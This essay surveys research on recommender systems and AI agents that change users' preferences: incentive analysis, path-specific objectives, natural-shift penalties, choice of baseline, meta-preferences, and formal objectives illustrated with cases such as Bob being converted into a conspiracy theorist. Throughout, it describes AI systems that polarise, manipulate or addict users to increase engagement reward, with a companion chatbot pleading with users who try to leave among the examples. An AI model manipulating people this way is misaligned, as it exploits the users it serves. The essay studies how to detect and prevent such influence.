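| Neutral, as above | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Neutral posts |
| Already polarised | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Inflammatory posts |
| Neutral, but clicks inflammatory posts with probability 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Inflammatory posts |

A system with a path-specific objective can still exploit changes that it had no incentive to cause, as with the already polarised user. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, even because the agent accidentally bumped into them, it takes the short path. Farquhar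 and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. It is less attractive in a feed, where the system would keep serving inflammatory posts to anyone who arrived polarised.

In the last row of the table, the inflammatory posts are what the user would click most even if her views never changed. The system has no incentive to polarise her, but does so as a side effect of giving her what she already likes. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this problem and say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that influence which isn't aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but admit that stability is hard to prove.

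Their recommender experiment ran Krueger and colleagues' simulation 100 times. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Each time they selected between recommenders, they scored them as if users' preferences had followed a default course. They tried three ways of setting that default, and all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

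But the simulated users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed users the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues also retested context swapping, a remedy from the 2020 paper. It moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step so that the recommender can't benefit from its own influence. Krueger and colleagues had found this worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. In the rerun, it slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more drift because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

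The path-specific effect is also hard to measure. A designer can't show someone an inflammatory post and also observe how she would have behaved if the post hadn't changed her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues say that beyond a single step, experiments can't generally identify the effect without further assumptions. A designer can compute it in a simulation, but a simulation of real users would have to accurately model how their preferences change.

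### Where the incentive test goes wrong

An incentive to change people is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with the incentive may never learn to act on it, and Carroll and colleagues point out that an untrained system with random settings could, by an extraordinary chance, behave as manipulatively as possible. More realistically, a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the human text it learns from. The models that steered readers towards sponsored books had no training incentive to sell them. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so removing those incentives is still worthwhile.

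Many good systems also have an incentive to change their users, which is a worse problem for a definition. If a tutoring app's reward is its pupils' exam results, there is a causal path from its lessons through their knowledge to its reward, and nobody would want to remove it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering is equally broad. A music service that introduces someone to jazz because jazz fans listen more would be tampering with her preferences, even if she is delighted. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by having the designers decide what is delicate before the mathematics is applied, a choice they describe as ethically complicated.

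A poor choice of nodes can also hide an incentive altogether. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. A diagram that contains only recorded clicks represents both students identically and has no node for the interests that a recommender might change. All the system's influence appears to run through clicks, which is the route its designers intended. The incentive to change interests appears only when the diagram includes a node for them.

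Labelling the nodes can be just as contentious. Farquhar and colleagues leave loyalty unprotected, which is reasonable for a news service that earns loyalty with good articles. If the makers of a companion chatbot also left loyalty unprotected, the chatbot would still have an incentive to plead with users who try to leave.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyses a case in which the test misses an incentive because the diagram treats one system as two. Many learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are.

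Suppose the actor chooses posts and the critic predicts clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect her real clicks. But the actor's utility is only the predicted clicks, which depend on the posts and the critic, so no path leads from the actor's decision through the user's opinions to its own utility. The critic doesn't choose posts and can't affect her opinions. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, neither part, taken separately, has an incentive to change the user. Yet if polarising posts get more clicks, an accurate critic will predict more clicks for them, and the actor will choose them.

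Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this set-up, the pair can be accurately modelled as a single agent that maximises the real reward. The diagram of that single agent again contains the path through the state it influences. So the criterion still works if applied to the whole system, but someone has to realise that the parts should be treated as one agent. That is easy for an actor and critic built to work together, and probably much harder for several systems that different teams run on the same platform.

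This case also suggests a weakness in the proposal to reward predicted clicks. A recommender that chooses posts and a model that predicts clicks closely resemble an actor and a critic. They are safe only while the model predicts the original user's behaviour. If the operator keeps retraining the model on clicks from people the recommender has already influenced, the model will come to predict a 90% click rate for the second inflammatory post, and the recommender will again get more reward by polarising users.

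Kasirzadeh and Evans object to the obvious solution of freezing the model because it would go out of date. Someone who takes up politics on her own would keep getting a feed chosen for her old interests. To avoid both problems, the operator would have to update the model for changes in users that would have happened anyway and ignore those that the recommender caused.

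## Measuring unwanted preference change against a baseline

To identify the preference changes that a recommender caused, an operator has to estimate how each user's preferences would have changed without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using records that platforms already keep. The paper calls the changes that would have happened anyway natural preference shifts, and uses them as a baseline to compare with the changes that occur under the recommender.

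### Forecasting a recommender's effect before deployment

A platform's logs record what it offered a user and what she chose, but not what she liked. Carroll and colleagues represent her preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and the item she chooses as another list, x_t. Her engagement with the item is the dot product x_t · u_t, which is high when the item matches her preferences.

Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The method uses a standard rule from economics, under which a user is more likely to pick an item the more she would enjoy it and the more items of that kind the feed offers. A neural network estimates her current preferences from her history. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the choice rule, make the logged choices probable.

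The network can then simulate how a user would respond to a recommender that nobody has deployed. In each round, the recommender offers some items, the network simulates the user's choice, and both are added to her history. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how her preferences would change.

But the old recommender has already influenced existing users, so a forecast that starts from their present tastes would miss any change the recommender has caused. The researchers therefore train another network to estimate a user's original preferences from her later behaviour, and one more to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

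The forecasts were still good when the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong choice rule, but they got worse as the error grew. The method needs a choice rule because, without one, different preferences could explain the same clicks.

### The distance formula

The designers next choose some "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that they are willing to trust. Other changes aren't necessarily bad, but a recommender that causes them deserves a closer look. The distance between the preferences that a policy π induces and the safe ones is

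D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe]

The formula evaluates the same chosen items twice, once using the user's preferences under the recommender and once using the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. It then sums the expected differences between the two values over time.

In an invented example, a user watches three videos about celebrity feuds, each with an item value of 1. She grows fond of the videos under the recommender, but if her preferences had shifted naturally, she would have come to like them slightly less.

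| Video | Induced preference | Natural preference | Initial preference | Induced minus natural | Induced minus initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The videos produce 1.7 units of engagement, but her natural self would have got only 0.5 from them, so the distance is 1.2. With her initial preferences as the baseline, the distance is 1.1.

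This "distance" can be negative if a feed makes someone enjoy its items less than she naturally would have. It also covers only the items she chooses. If the feud videos ended her interest in cookery, she would choose no cookery videos, so the sum would leave out that loss.

Carroll and colleagues train a recommender to maximise engagement minus a penalty for each of the two distances. Each distance is a difference between two engagement figures, so the objective simplifies to a weighted sum of engagement as valued by the user's actual preferences, by her initial ones and by her natural ones. The researchers weight all three equally.

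For the feud videos, the sum is 1.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.8. Suppose the recommender could instead show her gardening videos, which she always likes at 0.5. Three of those earn 1.5 in ordinary engagement, so an unpenalised recommender shows the feud videos. But the penalised score for the gardening videos is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the penalised recommender chooses them.

The penalty mostly discourages serving videos that her earlier or natural self wouldn't have enjoyed, but it leaves some incentive to change her. If two feeds led her to the same videos but one made her fonder of them, that feed would still score higher, because her actual engagement counts for a third of the total.

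### The simulated results

The researchers tested short-sighted recommenders, which maximise only immediate engagement, and recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, and the last column is the sum of the three kinds of engagement.

| Recommender | Valued by actual preferences | Valued by initial preferences | Valued by natural preferences | Sum |
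|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but from items that users' natural selves would on balance have disliked. Its sum is 35% lower than the short-sighted recommender's, and the short-sighted recommender's is 40% lower than the penalised reinforcement-learning system's. The short-sighted recommender pushed people in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but less far, so short-sightedness alone didn't prevent the problem.

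I would be wrong to read those percentages as measures of harm.

The penalised system was trained to maximise this sum, so its first place is unsurprising. Its loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, which is fair in comparison with the short-sighted recommender (5.28 against 5.71). Compared with unpenalised reinforcement learning, however, the loss is nearly 30%, which a company that had already switched to long-term optimisation would probably not consider slight.

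These results use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real platform could observe. When the researchers used the learned network for both training and scoring, the penalised recommender still scored higher. The network's estimate for that recommender was close to the true score (15.15 estimated, 15.52 true), but its estimate for the unpenalised one was more than double the true score (7.17 estimated, 3.36 true). An auditor using this method would have identified the worse recommender but greatly underestimated how bad it was.

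### What the simulation assumed about users

Each simulated user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle. Users' preferences start at around 130°. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80° and especially near 270°, which lets a recommender earn more reward from them. Reinforcement learning drove users towards one of these points. Under a random recommender, most users drifted towards the other, so their preferences changed considerably even in the "natural" course.

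The users' preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. Users move towards tastes that would make them enjoy the feed they expect, and they expect more of whatever is most common in the current one. They must pick something every time, so they cannot leave the app.

The logs also helped the network predict the baseline, because in half of them the old recommender offered a random mix 80% of the time, which is very close to that baseline. A platform that has always optimised for clicks may have few records like that.

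Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the setting so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that real people may change in more complex ways. They also use "preferences" to mean whatever drives the next choice, which is a poor guide to what someone wants in the long run. The experiment shows that the method can work when its assumptions roughly hold, but gives no evidence about how much real recommenders change people.

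### Which baseline?

The two baselines give similar answers in the feud video example, but they can differ. Suppose the user would have grown fond of the videos anyway, with natural preferences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Her preferences' distance from their natural course then falls from 1.2 to 0.2, while their distance from her initial preferences stays at 1.1. The feed and its effect on the screen are the same in both cases.

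Carroll and colleagues call the initial preferences a very crude baseline, since people change all the time. Their ideal baseline is how a person's tastes would develop if she could see all the available content and fully controlled how she changed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they instead use how tastes would develop under a recommender that offers a random mix of content.

Carroll and Ashton, who had criticised this choice, later worked together on *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. In it, Carroll and colleagues ask what should count as the absence of a recommender: random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Each of the main candidates gets some cases wrong.

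| Baseline | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Initial preferences | A news feed gives a reader a lasting interest in a subject she knew nothing about, and the formula penalises it. |
| Random recommender | A well-ordered series gives a beginner a love of chess. Random chess videos would have bored her, so the formula penalises the series. |
| No system | A teenager's friends are drawing him into an extremist group, and a feed makes him more moderate. The formula penalises the feed for changing his course. |
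| Rival system | A feed polarises its users exactly as its competitor would, and its distance is zero. |
| Ideal reflection | A feed scares a smoker into quitting with invented statistics. It passes, because on reflection she would have wanted to quit. |
| The person's own wishes about changing | A betting app persuades a customer that he wants to become a serious gambler, then helps him do it. |

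A random recommender also depends on what people upload. If most of the available posts are inflammatory, a random selection will be too, and the "natural" user will be someone who has read a lot of angry posts. A baseline with no system avoids this problem, but it is harder to estimate from a platform's logs, which contain only people who were using the platform. Some proposals for keeping AI systems open to correction use a similar do-nothing comparison.

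The ideal-reflection baseline is the most attractive in principle because it allows for learning and changes of mind. It is also the hardest to compute, because people might reach different conclusions depending on what they read first, and someone has to decide what counts as reflecting well.

### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones. They think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but that random recommendations are a poor way to define which shifts are wrong. They also object to path-specific objectives, because some people are happy for a recommender to change their tastes.

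Their alternative is to learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a person might enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about himself. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change both.

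People can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it, so Ashton and Franklin discuss preferences about one's future tastes as a separate matter. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. If a cookery feed slowly won him over, a measure of distance from his initial preferences would count against the feed, even though he wanted the change. People also care about how they change. Someone might be glad to come to like mushrooms by cooking with them but object to an app that conditioned him to like them.

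A recommender could show users how an item is likely to affect them and let them choose whether to see it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone listed as loving 1970s musicals could then say that the viewing behind that inference was an anomaly.

Asking for consent doesn't replace the forecasting method, because a recommender can only warn people about effects it can predict. Asking for consent also suits a single film better than a feed, where each post has little effect and the change comes from hundreds of them. Carroll and colleagues suggest a more workable version, which is to ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and perhaps to ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Answers to the second question are weak evidence on their own, since people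 whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could respond by changing people's meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. Using preferences about meta-preferences doesn't help, because a system could influence those too. Still, asking people about their meta-preferences is a clear improvement on assuming that a random feed represents what they would have wanted.

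### What makes a change legitimate

Nora Ammann raises a broader problem in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper. If human values are malleable and only some changes to them are legitimate, AI systems must avoid causing illegitimate changes without obstructing legitimate ones.

Her essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change by the process that produced it. A change is illegitimate if the person couldn't determine its course and correct it, or was seriously hindered from doing so. Two people might both give up meat, one after months of reading and trying recipes, the other at a retreat whose organisers kept the guests short of sleep and away from their families. The distance formula could give both the same score, because it compares their tastes at each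 step and not how those tastes were formed.

Ammann considers it illegitimate for a firm to steer its users towards more profitable behaviour, because the users play no meaningful part in the change and the design of the feed makes it harder to correct. This is convincing for compulsive scrolling but less so for someone who stumbles on a birdwatching video, watches more and buys binoculars. She didn't set out to change, but she could have stopped at any point.

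The requirement not to obstruct legitimate change matters just as much. Ammann imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting what someone wants to eat by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. A system could do similar damage without changing his tastes, by never suggesting anything new. The distance between his initial and current preferences would then be zero. Ashton and Franklin similarly worry about trapping people in preferences they want to leave behind.

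In a comment on Ammann's essay, one of the creators of the natural-shift method argues that, although it may block some good changes, it limits how bad a system's effects can be, because it stops the system from driving people into states that their natural selves would have judged badly. This is a reasonable defence of a cautious rule if the forecast is accurate, the penalty is heavy enough and the natural self is a decent judge. The teenager in the table shows how the last condition can fail.

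The same comment points out that even a perfectly benevolent company would have to specify which changes are legitimate. None of the baselines avoids this value judgement. As Carroll and colleagues note, natural shifts might make people more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised, and calling them "natural" doesn't show that a feed should preserve them. Relying on people's own wishes leaves much of the judgement to users, which seems right, but someone must still decide what to do when a person with an eating disorder wants to enjoy food less. To apply Ammann's test, someone must decide which hindrances are serious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also finds problems with all eight formal objectives it examines, which either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious.

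Using several baselines makes the judgement less arbitrary. The unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender scored poorly on both initial and natural preferences, so the case against it holds under either baseline. When baselines disagree, the choice between them matters much more, and a platform that chooses on its own can pick one that its feed already passes.

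## The conspiracy-video example: which of a person's preferences should count

Even with an agreed baseline, someone has to decide whether to trust the opinion a person holds before a change or the one they hold afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows how much the two can differ through the hypothetical example of Bob, who wants nothing to do with conspiracy videos. If a recommender turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want to watch them all the time.

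### Bob's two sets of preferences

At each step, the recommender either influences Bob with conspiracy content or does nothing. Influence makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the recommender does nothing, he has his original views at the next step. The table shows how much each version of Bob likes each action.

| | Recommender influences Bob | Recommender does nothing |
|---|---|---|
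| Original Bob's score | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob's score | 100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob also has preferences about what the system does when he is the other version. Original Bob doesn't want to be shown the videos even if he comes to enjoy them, and converted Bob would want the system to show them to his former self.

Computer scientists usually use a Markov decision process to model a system that acts repeatedly. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives every step a number. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. The probabilities then cover changes in θ as well as in the world. In Bob's case, the world never changes and θ has two values, original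 and converted.

The researchers include beliefs and moods in θ, because current methods of learning what people want can't cleanly separate these from preferences. A lie or an honest correction that changes Bob's opinion of a video therefore also changes θ.

A process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. Over three steps, original Bob gives constant inaction 30 points and constant influence −300. Converted Bob gives inaction −300 and influence 300. They prefer different policies, so the example is normatively ambiguous. A system is trained to increase a single quantity, so its designers have to decide how much each Bob's preferences count.

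An engineer who treats Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world, and writes a single reward function that depends on it, still has to decide which preferences count. The most natural version makes that decision by scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which has an unpleasant result in his case.

### Scoring each step by current preferences

The researchers call this objective "real-time reward". Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time approximately optimise it, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The objective is intuitively appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it.

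If the recommender influences Bob at every step, original Bob scores the first step at −100, and converted Bob scores every later step at 100. A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward.

| Horizon | Total for constant influence | Total for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Influence scores lower than doing nothing over one or two steps and higher over three or more. It scores 110 points lower at the first step and 90 points higher at each later step, so a longer horizon gives the system more time to make up the initial loss. (A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal for Bob at every horizon, which contradicts both the payoffs and the main text.) Original Bob objects to all three steps of the three-step plan, but real-time reward includes only his first −100.

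A defender of real-time reward could say that if conversion were really so terrible, original Bob would score it much lower than −100. The researchers reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. This is a good answer to tactical scoring, but it doesn't help if −100 sincerely understates how much Bob would mind. However, correcting the number would require a common scale for his scores before and after conversion, and it is unclear how to construct one.

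Another example in the appendix is a stronger objection to real-time reward because the person's original and changed selves both prefer inaction to influence. The original self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the changed self gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences her, although neither self wants it to, because the changed self scores both actions higher.

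### Natural evolution and the incentive to influence

To say when an objective encourages influence in general, the researchers compare a system's policy with one that always does nothing. A person's natural reward evolution is the set of courses that her reward function might take under inaction, with the probability of each. A policy influences the reward if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy π* does so:

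P(ξ^θ | π*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Here ξ^θ is the sequence of reward functions the person has over time, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects, such as when a feed polarises a reader just by showing her the inflammatory posts she already likes. It also covers what a good teacher does, because it applies whether or not the change is welcome.

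The paper's first theorem concerns real-time reward in a deterministic world with finitely many states and actions. The person has two possible reward functions, and a change from the original one to the other is permanent. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns more per step in the long run than the best policy that never changes her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, real-time reward creates an incentive to change her.

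The proof is similar to the arithmetic for Bob. In such a world, a fixed pattern of behaviour eventually repeats in a loop, so it has a definite average reward per step. Getting to the point where the system can change the person takes a limited number of steps and loses a limited amount of reward, which a longer horizon doesn't increase. The gain from having changed her keeps growing as the horizon lengthens, so changing her eventually earns more than any given policy of leaving her alone. There are only finitely many such policies, so at some horizon changing her earns more than all of them.

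The theorem does not apply to Bob, because he returns to his old views when the recommender stops. It could apply to a tutoring app if its pupils enjoyed a subject more once they understood it.

### Why a short horizon can also cause influence

Bob's case suggests limiting the system to one or two steps, but the paper's clickbait example shows why this isn't a general solution. A misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the feed and less engaged later.

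Suppose a trusting user gives news 5 points and clickbait 7 (the numbers are invented). After one piece of clickbait, she loses trust and gives news 2 points and clickbait 1. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system that plans two steps ahead takes the loss of trust into account and chooses news both times. This earns 10 points, while starting with clickbait earns at most 9.

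The best two-step plan is to show news and then clickbait, which scores 12 points, because nothing after the second step counts. If the system makes one plan and carries it out, the user sees the clickbait. If it instead makes a new two-step plan after each action, it never reaches the clickbait step and keeps showing her news.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. The researchers warn that longer horizons can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile for the system, such as building an addictive habit, which takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to plan. Whether real recommenders discover such strategies is an open question.

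It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has, because a recommender that seems to make one choice at a time can end up optimising for the long term. For example, it might always pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Those predictions depend on what it will recommend later in the session, so each time the company deploys the system, collects new data and retrains the predictor, the whole sequence of recommendations improves. The researchers show that with accurate enough predictions, repeating this process converges on the policy that long-term optimisation would have found. In practice, predictions are imperfect and users change, so the effect may be weaker.

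### Eight objectives

No horizon is safe in every case, so the researchers compare eight objectives that differ on which of Bob's preferences should count. In the table, Bob starts with his original views unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | What happens to Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by his preferences at that step | Converted, from three steps upwards | It pays to make him easier to please. |
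| Final reward | Every step by his preferences at the end | Converted, even with one step | His earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial reward | Every step by his preferences at the start | Left alone, but kept converted if he starts that way | It can lock in old preferences or bring about new ones. |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences he would have had under inaction | Left alone | It rules out judging by better preferences than he would have developed anyway. |
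| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave his natural evolution unchanged | Left alone | It forbids good influence along with bad. |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by his current preferences | Left alone, but kept converted if he starts that way | It can favour clickbait and makes systems less capable. |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one chosen set of preferences | Depends on the choice | Someone has to know which preferences are right. |
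| ParetoUD | Every version of him must rate it at least as highly as inaction | Left alone | It often permits only inaction. |

The researchers compare final reward to the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

Bob is an easy case for most of these objectives, but the clickbait example defeats several that protect him. Initial reward and natural shifts reward both choose clickbait, since the trusting user likes it and they ignore her later disillusionment. Real-time reward, which fails Bob, does well here if the horizon is long enough. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a bad result both for Bob and for the clickbait user, and they do it by choosing inaction in both cases. (The researchers treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.)

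### The reluctant poet

A system judged by initial reward, meaning only by the preferences someone starts with, can still gain by changing those preferences. The researchers illustrate this with an example adapted from a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

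Initial reward uses only the ambitious Derek's scores, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. He then comes to dislike the life he wanted, and by his new preferences each step is worth −10. This change doesn't increase the system's reward, but it is an unavoidable side effect of giving his earlier self what he wanted. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the system had done nothing.

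Under final reward, the optimal policy encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he ends up ambitious again and approves of the years he spent as a poet.

Optimizing for initial reward can also keep people in preferences they would otherwise outgrow. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and then loses interest by chance, the system will convert him again. In another example, a therapy chatbot is trained on what a user, Charlie, wants at the outset. If he endorses unhealthy thoughts at that point, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it periodically may not help, since by then Charlie may be asking for more of that encouragement.

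Sometimes, though, the initial preferences should take priority. The paper opens with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later orders fast food, there is a good case for holding her to her earlier rule, but also a case for respecting what she wants now. Neither initial nor real-time reward provides a way to weigh the two.

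### Influence that every self would accept

The most cautious answer is to let every version of the person veto a policy. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every reward function the person could come to have,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person expects from a policy when she judges every step with the preferences θ. Doing nothing always passes, because it is being compared with itself. ParetoUD therefore adds a second requirement, that no other acceptable policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

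This allows some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. Either career is therefore acceptable, while inaction fails the second requirement.

For Bob, however, only inaction passes the test. Each step of influence leaves original Bob 110 points worse off than if he were left alone, and nothing at other steps can make up for it. Converted Bob would gladly accept the influence, but both versions of him have to agree.

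Awkwardly, the criterion gives a veto to every self the system could create, including those it never would. Suppose a language app could make a pupil hate Spanish by drilling her badly. The possible self who hates Spanish might then veto ordinary lessons, even if the app never drilled anyone badly. A system that can change people in more ways has more possible selves to satisfy, so its range of acceptable actions can shrink as its abilities grow.

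The researchers say that the criterion ensures no harm to any self, but this means only no harm compared with inaction. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the criterion still permits only inaction, which returns him to his old views, and he currently rates those at −100 a step.

Philosophers have proposed similar tests for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge might produce the approval that is supposed to justify it, and proposed asking for approval both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to a series of actions. Bob's case passes Paul and Sunstein's test, which is a good reason to prefer Pettigrew's.

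### The same numbers with a welcome change

The researchers then give another example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would leave her energised, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. When tired, Diana rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. When energised, she rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired in future, although she knows she won't want it then.

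These payoffs are the same as Bob's, and the two people also change between states in the same way. Any general objective that uses only this information must therefore treat them alike. A system that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob and nudges Diana, while one that follows ParetoUD leaves both alone. If a system should leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch, no objective of this kind can produce both results.

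Some people will disagree that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting a rest. The researchers also classify the nudge as hard to assess. But their argument requires only one pair of cases with the same numbers and different right answers, and such pairs are easy to imagine.

A critic could object that the model doesn't record how the system changes each person, whether by misleading Bob or by simply reminding Diana of her plans. Ammann's test of legitimate change depends on this information. The model also doesn't let Bob directly score the change itself, only the steps before and after it. The researchers suggest adding such scores, which would formalize the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin discuss. Diana might then give a high score to becoming someone who exercises, while Bob might give a very low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist.

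They reply to the critic that designers will never elicit everything relevant, so some cases that deserve different treatment will still look the same. This is convincing for a social media feed, which affects people's hobbies, politics and travel plans at once. It matters less for a fitness app, whose makers can decide that the energised Diana's opinion should count for more, tell their customers so, and let them turn the nudges off.

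*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this framework and accepts that, once preferences can change, designers can't say what a system should do without assuming which preferences count. It treats ParetoUD as evidence that robustness alone makes alignment trivial. The criterion does permit only inaction in Bob's case, but it permits other actions in Taylor's. The paper proposes that designers align a system partly to the way people's evaluations change. To distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, the proposal would need a standard for judging changes, because the 2024 framework already describes how both of them change.

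## Defining intent without mental states: the four-part account of 2023

The numbers for Bob and Diana measure how much each version of a person likes what a system does, but not why the system does it. Suppose two video feeds each turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first shows him conspiracy videos because converted users watch more, and it would switch to something else if the videos stopped working. The second has a bug that shows everyone the same conspiracy video first. Bob ends up the same either way, but many people would say that only the first feed manipulated him, because in some sense it was trying to change him. It is hard to say what "trying" means for a feed without claiming that it has a mind.

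### Benefit instead of intent

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoided this difficulty by leaving intent out. They were writing about language agents, AI systems that can act only by producing text. On their definition, a language agent's message is manipulative if a person's response to it benefits the agent and has at least one of these causes:

- the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
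- the person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unsuitable emotion;
- the person was under pressure, because the agent would impose a cost for refusing.

The list combines the bypassing, trickery and pressure theories of manipulation, and any one of the causes is enough.

"Benefit" can mean higher reward in training. Kenton and colleagues took the benefit condition from biologists' work on deceptive animal signals. Biologists have to estimate what an animal gains in evolutionary fitness, whereas developers can usually look up what they trained a system to increase. The condition is meant to separate manipulation from error. Developers won't eliminate every reason a model might mislead people by chance, but they can change what it benefits from.

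Kenton and colleagues left out intent because it is hard to attribute to existing AI systems, and possibly to future ones. They also cited the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even people can manipulate others without being aware that they intend to.

An example from *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) shows how the definition works. A health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a particular meal. Suppose he feels ashamed, without good reason, and orders a salad next time. If the developers reward the assistant when users eat better, the message is manipulative. If they reward it only for accurate calorie counts, the same message with the same effect is an error. That distinction helps a developer looking for the cause, but it would mean little to the user.

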